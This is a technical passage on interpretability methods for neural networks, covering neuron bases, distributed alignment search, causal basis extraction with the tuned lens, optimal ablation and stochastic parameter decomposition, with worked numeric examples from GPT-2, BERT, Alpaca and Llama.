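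Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, needed about a hundredth as many units to account for a behaviour when they used MLP neurons instead of the entries of MLP outputs. They suggest this is because the neurons form a privileged basis. Vig and colleagues measured the tiny individual effects of layer-output entries in GPT-2, so those effects are poor evidence against using MLP neurons.

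### How far each argument reaches

A privileged basis makes features more likely to align with neurons, but Elhage and colleagues stress that it does not guarantee this. For example, adding a ReLU to both hidden units of the AND network changes only one hidden value, the −0.34 for input (0, 1), which becomes 0, and all four answers stay the same. Both units now belong to a privileged basis, but overwriting h₁ as in the earlier test still gives −0.26, the wrong answer, because the incoming weights still mix the two inputs. Training might have produced weights that mix them less, but only an experiment on the trained network can settle that. Geiger and colleagues ran such an experiment on a network with ReLUs, and learned rotations matched a proposed algorithm far better than groups of neurons did.

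The argument against fixed bases shows only that, if nothing favours the standard coordinates of the residual stream, we have no reason to expect a feature to lie along one of them. A feature still could. The symmetry also concerns only the finished model. Common optimisers such as Adam scale the update to each weight separately, so training could favour certain coordinates even where the architecture does not.

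A fixed basis can still work when a feature is distributed over several neurons. If a feature has all its weight on forty neurons that no other feature uses, overwriting all forty moves the feature completely and leaves the others alone, even though each neuron has only a small share of it. The share of the feature's weight outside the chosen set of neurons determines how much of the feature the intervention misses, and the overlap of other features with the set determines the side effects. A neuron basis fails when no set of neurons makes both the missed share and the overlap small.

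The case for trying other directions is strong in the residual stream but weaker for MLP neurons. In an MLP, it is reasonable to start with a set of neurons and look for signs that the set is inadequate.

### Signs that the basis is missing a feature

If no single coordinate has much effect, the basis may be missing the feature. A widely distributed feature produces this pattern because each share vᵢ² is small, but redundancy can produce it too. If two neurons carry the same information and later layers respond when either is active, overwriting one changes nothing. Overwriting both together works, so the neuron basis is fine in this case. Later layers may also compensate for a small change. To check, a researcher can hold the later blocks' outputs at their original values while overwriting the coordinate. If an effect now appears, compensation was probably hiding it.

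Sometimes the effect looks small only because the output measure is too coarse. In the AND network, overwriting h₁ leaves the answer at False, so a researcher who records only answers sees no effect. But O rises from −1.20 to −0.26, which is 73% of the way to its value on the source input.

When swapping individual basis components has small effects, the basis is more likely to have missed the feature if swapping the whole vector has a large effect. However, swapping the whole vector also transfers every other difference between the two inputs, and near the last layer it may transfer the finished answer. A useful control is a source input that has the same value of the feature as the base but differs from it in many other ways. If swapping the whole vector still changes the output measure, information other than the feature can affect that measure.

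The coordinates may also matter only in combination, even though each neuron represents its own feature cleanly. The gap between separate and joint effects in GPT-2 fits both this explanation and distributed features.

Side effects on unrelated behaviour are another sign. If overwriting the neurons for grammatical number also makes the model worse at arithmetic, those neurons may help represent both. Alternatively, the intervention may have pushed the network into a state it never normally reaches, which can harm many behaviours at once. The control with random neurons helps distinguish these explanations.

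The supposedly unrelated behaviour may also depend on the feature itself. The choice between "it" and "they" depends on grammatical number, for example, so a clean intervention on number should also change the model's pronouns. If side effects remain in every basis the researcher tries, the cause may be superposition, which another rotation will not remove.

Finally, an interchange intervention may succeed for most pairs of inputs and fail consistently for a few, as with h₁ in the AND network. A wrong basis can cause this, but so can an incomplete hypothesis about what the network computes. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They trained GPT-2 small to evaluate statements of the form "(A and B) or C", then looked for a subspace that held the final answer. At one site the best subspace they found had an IIA of about 78%.

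Li and colleagues then grouped the inputs by which pairs they could swap successfully in both directions. In one group "A and B" was false, so the answer depended only on C, and in the other it was true. Swaps usually worked within a group but often failed between groups. The hypothesis had left out "A and B" as a separate variable, and once the researchers added it, they found a nearly perfect match for it at another site. They had used learned subspaces throughout, so a fixed basis did not cause the failed swaps.

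## Learning a subspace for a variable named in advance

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a subspace that holds one variable of a proposed algorithm, which the researcher names in advance. Training finds directions in which swapping activations changes the network's output the same way that swapping the variable would change the algorithm's output. Geiger and colleagues proposed DAS in 2023 to replace searches through groups of neurons. Those searches are slow, and they fail if the network mixes its variables across neurons, as the rotated AND network does.

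### From a hypothesis to training pairs

The researcher begins by writing a high-level causal model of the task. In the first experiment of Geiger and colleagues, the input is a list of four objects, w, x, y and z. The correct answer is True if w = x and y = z, or if neither pair is equal. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are True, while (A, B, C, C) is False. A natural algorithm checks whether w = x, checks whether y = z, and compares the two results. It has two intermediate variables, "left pair equal" and "right pair equal".

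The researcher next builds training examples, each with a base input, a source input and a label from the causal model. For example, the base A, A, B, C and the source D, E, F, F both have the answer False. If "left pair equal" takes its value from the source, it changes from true to false. Both of the base's pairs then count as unequal, so the algorithm returns True. This is the label, the output the network should give once the researcher has swapped the correct part of its state. An intervention that merely copied the source's answer would give False and fail on this example.

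### Training the rotation

The network's weights stay frozen throughout. Training adjusts only an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates the activation vector at one chosen site onto new axes. The researcher reserves the first k of these axes for the variable. If h is the activation vector on the base and h′ the vector on the source, the distributed interchange gives

h* = R⁻¹(P₀Rh + P₁Rh′)

P₁ keeps the first k rotated coordinates and sets the others to zero, and P₀ does the reverse. The new vector therefore has the source's values in the variable's k coordinates and the base's values in the rest. To swap a second variable from a second source, the researcher reserves another block of coordinates and adds another term.

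When there is only one variable, the axes outside its subspace don't matter, and a smaller matrix is enough. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, a study discussed below, use the equivalent of

h* = h + QQᵀ(h′ − h)

where Q has k columns of length 1 at right angles to one another. For a two-dimensional subspace of a 512-dimensional vector, this cuts the number of learned values from 262,144 to 1,024. The formula also shows that training determines a subspace but not the individual directions within it. Rotating the columns of Q among themselves leaves QQᵀ unchanged, so a single learned column has no meaning of its own.

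After the swap, the network continues from h* to its output. The loss for one example is

−log p(y*)

where y* is the causal model's label and p(y*) is the probability that the network gives to it. If this probability is 0.2, the loss is about 1.6, and if it is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. Gradient descent traces the loss back through the frozen layers to R and adjusts R to lower the total over all the examples. R stays orthogonal at every step, so it can rotate the activations but not stretch them.

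The researcher then measures IIA on pairs held out from training, counting a swap as a success if the network outputs y*. The formal definition of IIA covers every combination of base and source, but researchers sample them because a thousand inputs give a million combinations.

### Equality in a small network

Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer ReLU network on the equality task, representing each object by a random vector. The network solved the task perfectly, even with vectors that were not in its training data. They then ran DAS for three causal models that also solve the task. The first has both equality variables, the second has only "left pair equal", and the third stores only the identity of the first object and computes the rest in the final step.

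The table gives the best IIA in the first layer. The labels were balanced, so guessing would score about 0.5.

| Causal model | DAS | Search over neuron groups | Closest neuron-aligned match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equality variables | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Left equality only | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The network therefore seems to compute both equalities in its first layer. In the next two layers, the best IIA for the model with both variables fell to 0.67 and 0.53, presumably because the network had begun to combine the two equalities into an answer.

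The experiment shows that DAS beat the two neuron baselines, but it doesn't establish how well the best group of neurons would do. The search tried only windows of adjacent neurons, although the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. An exhaustive search for groups of 16 among 32 neurons would have tested about 600 million of them. The last column comes from replacing each learned direction with a nearby single neuron. For the model with both variables, this gave a better assignment of neurons than the search did (0.73 against 0.60), so the search missed good groups. A trained mask over neurons might have found better ones.

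The DAS scores are the best of three runs and come from the training pairs. This matters little, because the matrix has at most 1,024 entries and training used 640,000 examples. The size of the subspaces matters more. The score of 1.00 came from a layer of 16 neurons with eight dimensions for each variable, so the two subspaces together filled the layer. With two dimensions each, the score was still 0.97.

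### An entailment variable that came apart

In their second experiment, Geiger and colleagues used BERT, an early transformer language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence entails another. The two sentences differ in one word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails "A man is talking to someone in a car", because every taxi is a car. Negation reverses the relation, so "The people are not playing sitars" does not entail "The people are not playing instruments". The proposed causal model has one variable for whether the differing word in the first sentence entails its counterpart in the second, and another for whether the sentences contain a negation.

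A rotation covering every token would have needed a matrix with 15.4 billion entries, so the researchers looked only at the token whose final vector BERT uses for its classification. In layer 9, DAS found a 256-dimensional subspace for each variable with an IIA of 1.00. The entailment variable alone reached 1.00 with 64 dimensions. The closest neuron-aligned matches scored about 0.5, no better than chance. These are again training scores, and even the single-token rotation matrix has about 590,000 entries, compared with 10,000 to 24,000 training examples. Accuracy on unseen pairs, which the researchers tracked separately, therefore matters more here than it did for the small network.

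Even a perfect score would not show that BERT had computed the entailment relation by this point. The researchers froze the first rotation and learned a second one inside the entailment subspace, using pairs labeled as if half of that subspace held the identity of one of the two words. The second rotation reached an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98, so the subspace was closer to a record of the two words than of the relation between them.

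The first test could not have revealed this, because swapping a subspace that holds both "taxi" and "car" also transfers the relation between them. The output then changes just as it would if the subspace held only the relation. The test that does distinguish these cases scored only 0.51 inside the equality network's "left pair equal" subspace, so that subspace held the relation between the objects but not the objects themselves.

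BERT's answer here has only two values, so a subspace that recorded something less specific than the word's identity, such as how general the word is, might also have passed the test.

### Learning the size of the subspace

With ordinary DAS, the researcher has to choose k, the size of the subspace. For a vector with 1,024 entries, there are 1,024 possible sizes, and each needs its own training run. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the size along with the rotation.

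It does this with a mask over the rotated coordinates. For a variable whose block of coordinates runs from boundary a to boundary b, the i-th entry of the mask is

Mᵢ = σ((i − a)/β) · σ((b − i)/β)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The boundaries are learned, and the temperature β controls how sharp they are. If a = 0 and b = 3, entries 1 and 5 of the mask are 0.64 and 0.12 at a temperature of 1, but practically 1 and 0 at a temperature of 0.1. During training, each rotated coordinate is a blend:

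h* = R⁻¹((1 − M) ∘ Rh + M ∘ Rh′)

The symbol ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The researchers lower the temperature from 50 to 0.1 during training and round the mask to zeros and ones before testing.

Two boundaries are enough here because the rotation can move any set of orthogonal directions into the block between them. A mask over neurons needs a separate value for each neuron, because the important ones could be anywhere in the list.

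### Price tags in Alpaca

Wu and colleagues tried the method on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model tuned to follow instructions. They prompted the model to say yes only if an item's price was between two given amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and then gave it the price. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time.

The researchers compared four causal models that all solve the task. In one of their examples, the base has a bracket of 2.50 to 7.50 and a price of 1.50, and the source has a bracket of 3.50 to 8.50 and a price of 9.50. The correct answer is no for both. If the variable "price is above the lower bound" takes its value from the source, the base's price counts as inside its bracket, and the label is yes.

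They trained on 20,000 examples, tested on 1,000 held-out ones and reported the best of three runs. As a baseline, they replaced the learned rotation with a random one.

| Causal model | Variables swapped | Best IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Is the price above the lower bound? | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | The same, and is it below the upper bound? | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
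| Midpoint distance | The midpoint of the bracket | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | Both bounds together | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The midpoint model's score of 0.70 is only 0.10 above its baseline in the last column, while the left-boundary model's score is 0.40 above its own. The first two models are compatible, since the first describes part of the second. Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca checks the price against each bound and combines the results.

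The low scores for the other two models apply only to the tokens from the price onwards, because the researchers didn't search the earlier tokens, where the bracket appears. Alpaca must have some record of the two bounds to compare the price with them, but it could keep that record at the earlier tokens. The experiment shows that the later tokens carry the results of the comparisons much more clearly than they carry the bracket.

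In successful runs, each variable needed only 5–10% of the 4,096 dimensions. When training found no subspace with a causal role, the boundaries usually closed until no dimensions remained between them, which makes such failures easy to recognise.

The researchers also tested whether the subspaces depended on details of the training prompts. A rotation trained with the bracket 5.49 to 8.49 worked as well for the bracket 2.51 to 5.51, with IIAs of 0.94 and 0.95. The two-boundary alignment scored 0.83 both when irrelevant sentences preceded the instruction and when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". With the new answer words, the subspaces transferred poorly only at the last token in the top layers, probably because the model has begun to choose its answer word there.

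IIA is hard to interpret when the network itself makes mistakes. The two-boundary model reached an IIA of 0.88 on prompts that Alpaca answered correctly and 0.71 on prompts it answered wrongly. This suggests that Alpaca uses the same mechanism when it is wrong but narrowly misses the right answer. IIA can also exceed the network's accuracy, as it did for the left-boundary model, because a swap sometimes leaves the network in a better state than it reached by itself.

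### Choosing the site and the dimension

DAS searches for directions within one activation vector, so the researcher must still choose which vectors to search. Swapping whole vectors takes little compute and can narrow the choice. Feucht and colleagues did this in Llama-3.1-8B for questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" From about layer 18 onwards, swapping the whole vector at the last token transferred the finished answer. At layer 15, the same swap transferred only the number of days. For example, if the source is "two days after Monday" and the base is "five days after Thursday", transferring the number of days should give "Saturday", two days after Thursday. The model gave the answer expected from such a transfer in 81% of cases.

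Swapping the whole vector at this token could not transfer the starting day alone. The number of days arrives there first, so a full swap that moves the starting day also moves the number of days. A learned subspace is most useful in this situation, because the researcher already knows that the information is present and only needs to separate it.

Once the token is chosen, researchers usually sweep over layers. It's worth testing the vector both before and after each MLP block, since the computation may happen inside the block. The sweep should also include a site where the variable can't be present. Wu and colleagues learned a subspace at the token just before the price, where Alpaca has not yet processed the price and so can't have compared it with anything. A high score at such a site would suggest a flaw in the experiment.

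A search of one token at a time misses a variable that the network spreads over several tokens. Joining the vectors of ten Alpaca tokens would require a rotation with 1.6 billion entries, more than Wu and colleagues' hardware could handle. HyperDAS, a later extension of the method, trains a second network to choose both the token positions and the subspace.

A subspace with a larger dimension k can hold more complicated variables, and Feucht and colleagues found that the largest one they tried was usually the best. But it can also hold more information unrelated to the variable, and when k reaches the full width, the swap replaces the whole vector. A sensible choice is the smallest k beyond which held-out IIA stops rising. In the equality network, going from one dimension per variable to two raised IIA from 0.88 to 0.97, but going from two to eight added only 0.03.

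The result also depends on where training starts, because gradient descent can settle on a poor rotation. Researchers usually train several times with different random seeds. Feucht and colleagues also started their subspaces within the principal components that explained at least 90% of the variance in the training activations. If a researcher reports only the best result from many sites, sizes and seeds, the final score should come from pairs that weren't used to select it.

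### Why the pairs determine what training finds

Gradient descent uses only the pairs and their labels, not the variable's name, so it searches for any subspace that produces those labels.

In the equality task, the same base and source can have different labels under different hypotheses. Suppose the base is A, A, B, B and the source is C, C, D, E. The left pair is equal in both, so swapping "left pair equal" should leave the base's answer at True. Swapping the first object would instead turn the base into C, A, B, B, for which the answer is False. This example therefore separates the two hypotheses. Collecting more examples doesn't help separate them if the label is the same under both.

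The most common mistake is to learn a subspace that carries the model's finished answer instead of the intended variable. Suppose a researcher wants to find grammatical number in a model that has read "The key" or "The keys". If every training label is simply the source's verb, a subspace that carries the model's choice between "is" and "are" fits the data as well as one that carries grammatical number. Ruling this out requires training pairs whose label differs from both the base's answer and the source's. Such pairs are easy to build in the months task of Feucht and colleagues. With "two months after April" as the base and "six months after October" as the source, the base's answer is June and the source's is April. Swapping the starting month should give December, two months after October, while swapping a subspace that carried the answer would give April.

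The set also needs pairs for which the output should stay the same. Without them, nothing in training keeps other information out of the subspace, which is the same problem that Davies and colleagues had with their mask. A variant called multi-task DAS addresses this by adding a second term to the loss, which penalises a swap meant for one attribute, such as a city's language, if it changes the model's answers about others, such as the city's continent.

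But too many unchanged labels inflate the score, because an intervention that does nothing succeeds on every pair whose label equals the base's answer. If 60% of the pairs are like this, an IIA of 0.60 is no evidence for the subspace, since doing nothing gives the same score. Using a task with many possible answers helps, because a wrong subspace is less likely to produce the right month by chance than the right one of two answers.

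Researchers, including Feucht and colleagues and Li and colleagues, often keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly. This prevents the network's ordinary mistakes from looking like failures of the hypothesis. The resulting explanation covers only the cases the network gets right, so the network's errors need a separate investigation.

### Months, weekdays and sums in Llama

Feucht and colleagues used DAS as one of several steps in testing how Llama answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Earlier work had found that language models represent months and weekdays in circles, so a model might naturally answer by moving six places around the circle.

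They ran DAS separately for months, weekdays, hours of the day and ordinary addition, with three variables each: the starting value, the offset and the output. Each task had 3,584 training pairs and 512 test pairs. The results changed sharply at the MLP block of layer 18. Just before it, the IIA for the starting value was 93.4% for months, 98.7% for weekdays and 94.0% for hours, and the IIA for the offset was slightly higher on average. Just after it, the IIA for the starting month had dropped by about 80 points, while the output could now be swapped with an IIA of 85.2% for months, 98.3% for weekdays and 94.3% for hours. We would expect this if the block combines the two inputs into a result. The pattern was less clear for addition, where the IIA reached 96.6% for the output but only 61.7% and 63.8% for the two inputs.

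The subspaces for different tasks overlapped most around these layers, so the researchers tried swaps between tasks. They combined the output subspaces for months and addition, then transferred the contents from a months question to an addition prompt. When the months question was "six months after August", the model tended to answer the addition prompt with 14, the sum of 6 and 8. It might have answered 2 if the months subspace had held the answer "February". Such swaps gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting those in which the model added an unexplained extra 100. Sums of 9 and 21 stayed distinct, although both correspond to September.

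Llama therefore seems to add the numbers in the ordinary way and then convert the sum to a month. The subspace for "output month" held a number, much as BERT's entailment subspace held two words. In both cases the variable the researchers had named was a function of what the subspace contained, so swapping the contents always swapped the variable too. A subspace can have a high IIA for a variable as long as it holds something from which later layers can compute that variable.

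The cross-task swaps also helped explain some of the model's errors. The researchers transferred the output subspaces from months questions that Llama answers wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", into addition prompts. Across these questions, the model then produced the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63% of interventions. The model often does the addition correctly but fails to convert the sum to a month.

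The researchers then used the learned subspace for the sum to find individual neurons. In layer 18, they found 28 MLP neurons, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer, whose output pointed largely into the subspace. Zero-ablating these 28 lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while zero-ablating all the others in the layer lowered it only to 86%. The same investigation can thus use a learned basis first and then a fixed one. The evidence is weaker for weekdays, where the sums came out shifted by four, and the researchers don't claim to know how Llama numbers the days.

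### Sorting the inputs on which a subspace fails

An IIA of 78% could mean that a subspace works fairly well on all inputs, or perfectly on some and not at all on others. Li and colleagues developed a procedure to distinguish these cases, and it found the missing variable in the "(A and B) or C" task described earlier.

The procedure starts from a subspace that DAS or another method has found. The researchers swap the subspace's value between every two inputs in a sample, in both directions, and link two inputs if both swaps give the predicted output. They then look for large groups in which at least 98% of the possible links exist, and train a classifier to predict an input's group from its features. If the classifier works on new inputs, the groups reflect a real difference between inputs, and the features the classifier uses may show what that difference is.

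In the logic task, Li and colleagues then repeated the procedure on "A and B", the variable it had revealed. They took an imperfect subspace for that variable from an earlier layer, sorted the inputs again, and found that the groups differed in the value of A. Two rounds were therefore enough to recover the structure of the algorithm. The groups fitted "(A and B) or C" rather than "(A or C) and (B or C)", two formulas that the network's answers could not distinguish because they give the same result for every input.

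In a harder case from *RAVEL*, the benchmark on separating attributes of an entity, Li and colleagues used multi-task DAS to find a subspace in Llama-3.1-8B for the language people speak in a city. Its IIA on held-out pairs was only 14.3%. Sorting produced one group of mainly English-speaking cities and another of mainly Spanish-speaking ones, each with an IIA of about 98%. Li and colleagues conclude that training had kept the other attributes out of the subspace but had also excluded most of the information about language.

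The high scores within groups are weak evidence of what the subspace contains. If the base and the source are both English-speaking cities, the predicted answer is still English, so an intervention with no effect would pass. Swaps between cities with different languages are the more informative test, and these mostly failed. The same check applies whenever the inputs in a successful group share one value of the variable.

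### Variables that nobody has proposed

The main limit of DAS is that it can only test a variable someone has already thought of. Testing only the identity of the first object in the equality network would have given an IIA of 0.52 and no indication that the network was computing equalities. In the Llama study, the researchers found the sum because the results for months resembled those for addition, which suggested another experiment. Training on months had not revealed it. The sorting procedure can improve a hypothesis, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that it needs a specified task and a candidate hypothesis to start from. They also tested it mostly on hypotheses with a single variable.

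A network can therefore score poorly even if it implements an interpretable algorithm. Wu and colleagues give two possible reasons. The researcher may not have tried the right causal model, or the network may store the variable in a way that no linear subspace captures. A more flexible map could capture it, but such maps have their own risks.

Wu and colleagues note that even an IIA of 100% may identify only one of several correct descriptions of the network. A perfect score guarantees that the description is correct only if every combination of inputs has been tested, and experiments test only a sample. Because training selects the subspace for its effect on the output, it can exploit accidental structure, even in a network with random weights.

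## Learning which directions matter most when ablated

A researcher with no variable in mind can still learn a basis by searching for the directions whose ablation changes the output most, instead of training directions to match a causal model's predictions.

Suppose a network's output is h₁ + h₂ and its hidden state is (1, 1), so the output is 2. Zero-ablating different directions gives different pictures of this network:

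| Ablated direction | Hidden state afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the first neuron | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 1), the second neuron | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, −1)/√2 | (1, 1) | 2 |

The neuron ablations suggest two equally important parts, but the rotated ablations show that the output depends only on the neurons' sum, not their difference. The drops in output for any two perpendicular directions add up to 2, so rotating the basis here doesn't increase the total influence but can concentrate it in one direction.

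Ablating a rotated direction can also reveal redundancy between neurons. If h₁ and h₂ were both 1 and the output were the larger of the two, zeroing either neuron would leave the output at 1, while ablating (1, 1)/√2 would lower it to 0.

A researcher can try every angle in two dimensions, but needs an optimiser when vectors have a thousand entries. Causal basis extraction (CBE) uses an optimiser to find influential directions one at a time.

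### The tuned lens

CBE comes from work on the tuned lens, a tool for reading a language model's provisional prediction at an intermediate layer. An older tool, the logit lens, passes the residual stream at that layer straight to the unembedding, the final linear map that turns the last layer's vector into logits. This works only if the intermediate layer represents its prediction in the same directions as the last layer. It works badly for some models, such as BLOOM 560M and OPT 125M, where the logit lens gave a very high probability to the current input token at many layers.

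The tuned lens adds a trained translator for each layer:

logits = Unembed(Ah + b)

The matrix A and the vector b map the layer's activation vector h to the form that the unembedding takes as input. Training leaves the model frozen and brings the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction. Pythia 410M has activation vectors of 1,024 entries and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so each layer's translator (A and b) has about a million values, while a new unembedding would have about 51 million per layer.

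The tuned lens is still a probe, so it could predict well from information that the model doesn't use. Its developers designed CBE to check whether it does.

### How CBE chooses its directions

The influence of a direction v on a function f, such as the lens, is the average change in f's prediction when we erase v:

σ(v; f) = average over h of D(f(h) ‖ f(r(h, v)))

Here r(h, v) is the activation vector after the erasure. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

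D(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q)

If the lens gives "is" and "are" probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 before the erasure and 0.5 each afterwards, the divergence is about 0.28 bits. The formula doesn't use the correct answer, so a direction can have a large influence even if erasing it improves the predictions.

The method erases directions by mean ablation because zero ablation would exaggerate the influence of any component of h that is large and nearly constant. A lens may use such a component like the constant term b.

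CBE first looks for the unit vector v₁ with the greatest influence. It then looks for the most influential v₂ at right angles to v₁, the most influential v₃ at right angles to both, and so on. The procedure resembles principal component analysis, with influence in place of variance.

Each search uses the same batch of 131,072 tokens and the L-BFGS optimiser, which estimates the curvature of the objective from recent gradients. The search converged faster when it started from the singular vectors of the lens's linear map than from random directions. With a perfect optimiser, influence could never rise from one direction to the next, because each search has fewer directions to choose from than the one before. In practice it sometimes rises because a search can stop at a local maximum, so CBE sorts the directions by influence at the end.

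The method requires a lot of computation, because a complete basis for one layer of Pythia 410M takes 1,024 searches in sequence. The developers suggest optimising a whole subspace at once, which would also avoid having to fix one direction before searching for the next.

### Testing the directions on the model

The developers ran CBE on the tuned lens at layer 18 of Pythia 410M and then ablated the same directions in the model. For each direction, they ran the model on a sample of text, erased the direction at every token position in that layer, and measured the KL divergence between the resulting output and the model's normal output.

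The directions' influence on the lens correlated strongly with their influence on the model (Spearman correlation of 0.89). No direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model. The model was somewhat more sensitive than the lens overall, and even the least influential directions changed its output by at least 0.002 bits.

This result is good evidence for the lens, because CBE chose the directions for their effect on the lens and their effect on the model was measured independently. It is weaker evidence that CBE found the directions that matter most to the model, because CBE didn't select for those. The lens uses one token position at a time, so it can't reveal information that later attention heads carry to other positions, even though ablating that information would change the model's output there.

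Part of the correlation may also come from variance. Erasing a direction along which the activations vary widely tends to change almost anything computed from them, so the effects on even a poor lens might correlate somewhat with the effects on the model. Repeating the test with principal components would show how much of the 0.89 correlation comes from variance.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023), a paper on how models compensate for ablated parts, describes this work as intervening in a learned "causal basis". The lens has no later layers that could compensate, so if the model compensated strongly, some directions would matter to the lens but not to the model. No such directions appeared, which suggests that compensation hid little of the effect of ablation at this layer.

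A second experiment tested whether an intervention changes the lens's predictions in the same way as the model's. At each layer of Pythia 160M, the developers replaced the contents of the subspace spanned by the ten most influential directions at one token with those from a random other input. They compared the changes in the lens's and the model's log-probabilities using a form of cosine similarity that gives less weight to rare tokens. The changes were more similar at later layers, and at every layer they were somewhat more similar for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

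### What the ranking leaves out

CBE's objective does not favour interpretable directions, and the search can merge features that another basis keeps apart. Suppose h₁ and h₂ in the opening example carry separate features that vary independently with mean 0 and variance 1. If we measure influence by the mean squared change in the output, each neuron has an influence of 1 and the direction (1, 1)/√2 has an influence of 2. The search would choose this mixture of the two features first, leaving only (1, −1)/√2, which also mixes them and has no influence.

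Giving each feature its own output does not solve this. If the network had two outputs, h₁ and h₂, every direction would have the same influence, so the search would not favor the two unmixed ones.

The mixture can still correctly describe what the output depends on. If later layers use only the sum, a researcher can control the output by overwriting the sum, but can't use it to tell which features the network represents.

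Averaging over ordinary text also hides rare features. Suppose a feature appears on one token in a thousand, and erasing its direction there changes the prediction by one bit. If the erasure has no effect elsewhere, the direction's average influence is 0.001 bits, less than that of the least influential direction in the Pythia experiment. Running CBE on text where the feature is common would help, but the researcher needs some idea of which feature to look for.

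Finally, CBE's directions are orthogonal, so it finds at most one per dimension. When a network stores more features than it has dimensions, as with the triangle of features in a plane, CBE can't give each feature its own direction.

### Learning the replacement value: optimal ablation

The effect of an ablation depends on the replacement value as well as the direction. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, keep the ablated part fixed and learn its replacement value. The part can be a neuron, a direction, an attention head or a whole layer, so their method works in any basis.

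An ablation can harm a model in two ways. Deletion removes information the model needs. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one or puts the model in a state it never reached in training. A measure of a part's importance should capture only the harm from deletion.

Suppose an activation is 1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half, and later layers use only its size, not its sign. Its mean is 0, so mean ablation changes the size from 1 to 0 on every input and disrupts the output. Since the size is always 1, it carries no information about the input, and all of the damage comes from spoofing. Replacing the activation with a constant 1 causes no damage.

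Optimal ablation looks for the constant a* that does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x))

M(x) is the model's normal output on input x, M(x, a) is its output with the part set to a, and L is the loss between them. The constant a* has the lowest average loss of any replacement that doesn't depend on the input. This includes random replacements such as resampling, because their loss is an average over the constants they might draw, which can't be lower than the loss of the best constant. Any additional damage from mean ablation or resampling is therefore spoofing, by Li and Janson's definition. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

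They compared the methods on GPT-2 small with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They ablated each attention head and MLP block separately. For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11% as much loss as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. So most of the loss measured with the usual ablations came from spoofing, even with mean ablation, the mildest of the three.

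The methods differed less in how they ranked the components. Li and Janson compared each ranking with the one from interchange interventions whose source prompts differed only in the names. The rank correlation was 0.91 for optimal ablation, 0.83 for both mean ablation and resampling, and 0.59 for zero ablation. A researcher who needs only a rough ranking therefore gives up less by using mean ablation than the raw losses suggest.

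Spoofing is a greater concern for CBE because CBE searches for the direction whose mean ablation changes the output most. This search may favour directions for which the mean is a disruptive value over those that carry the most information. Using the best constant for each direction would avoid this, but would require a second optimisation inside the first. Li and Janson also used optimal ablation to build a lens, and report that it predicts better and is more causally faithful than earlier lenses.

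### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition learns which parts of a network can be ablated, but the parts are pieces of its weights, not directions in its activations. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, split each weight matrix W into a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ U꜀V꜀ᵀ

Each subcomponent takes the dot product of the incoming activation vector with V꜀ and adds that multiple of U꜀ to the matrix's output. An MLP's neurons already provide one such decomposition of its down-projection matrix, in which each V꜀ has a 1 for one neuron and zeros elsewhere. Ablating a subcomponent is then the same as zeroing its neuron. Stochastic parameter decomposition instead learns V꜀ and U꜀. The vectors don't have to be orthogonal, and there can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns.

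The method assumes that a network needs only some of its subcomponents on any given input. A subcomponent's causal importance g, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much it resists ablation on that input. At 0, we can ablate the subcomponent by any amount without changing the output, while at 1 we can't ablate it at all without changing the output. Measuring g directly for every subcomponent and input would take far too long, so a very small neural network for each subcomponent predicts it from the dot product of V꜀ with the incoming vector.

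Training tests these predictions by multiplying each subcomponent by a random mask:

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays fully on. If g is 0.95, the mask reduces it by at most 5%, and if g is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1.

The method optimises for three goals together: the subcomponents should sum to the original weights, the randomly masked network should give the same output as the original, and the values of g should be as small as possible. Without the penalty on g, training could set every value to 1 and ablate nothing. The researchers mask one layer at a time as well as all layers together, because masking all layers at once gives a noisy training signal.

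The masks are random because ablating all the supposedly unimportant subcomponents together could hide a mistake. If one subcomponent adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so both look unimportant even though removing either one alone would change it by 5. Random masks usually reduce the two by different amounts, so the logit changes, which shows that the network's output depends on them.

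### Does it improve on fixed bases and dictionaries?

Bushnaq and colleagues write that many causal experiments assume a basis, whereas their method "learns the basis in which causal interventions are made". This distinguishes it from neuron ablation, but not from CBE or distributed alignment search, which also learn their directions. The larger differences are that their method intervenes on the weights and that the set of subcomponents it ablates changes with the input.

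Subcomponents also differ from the features in a sparse dictionary, which split into ever finer ones as the dictionary grows (feature splitting). Bushnaq and colleagues argue that subcomponents can't keep splitting like this because they have to sum to the original weights.

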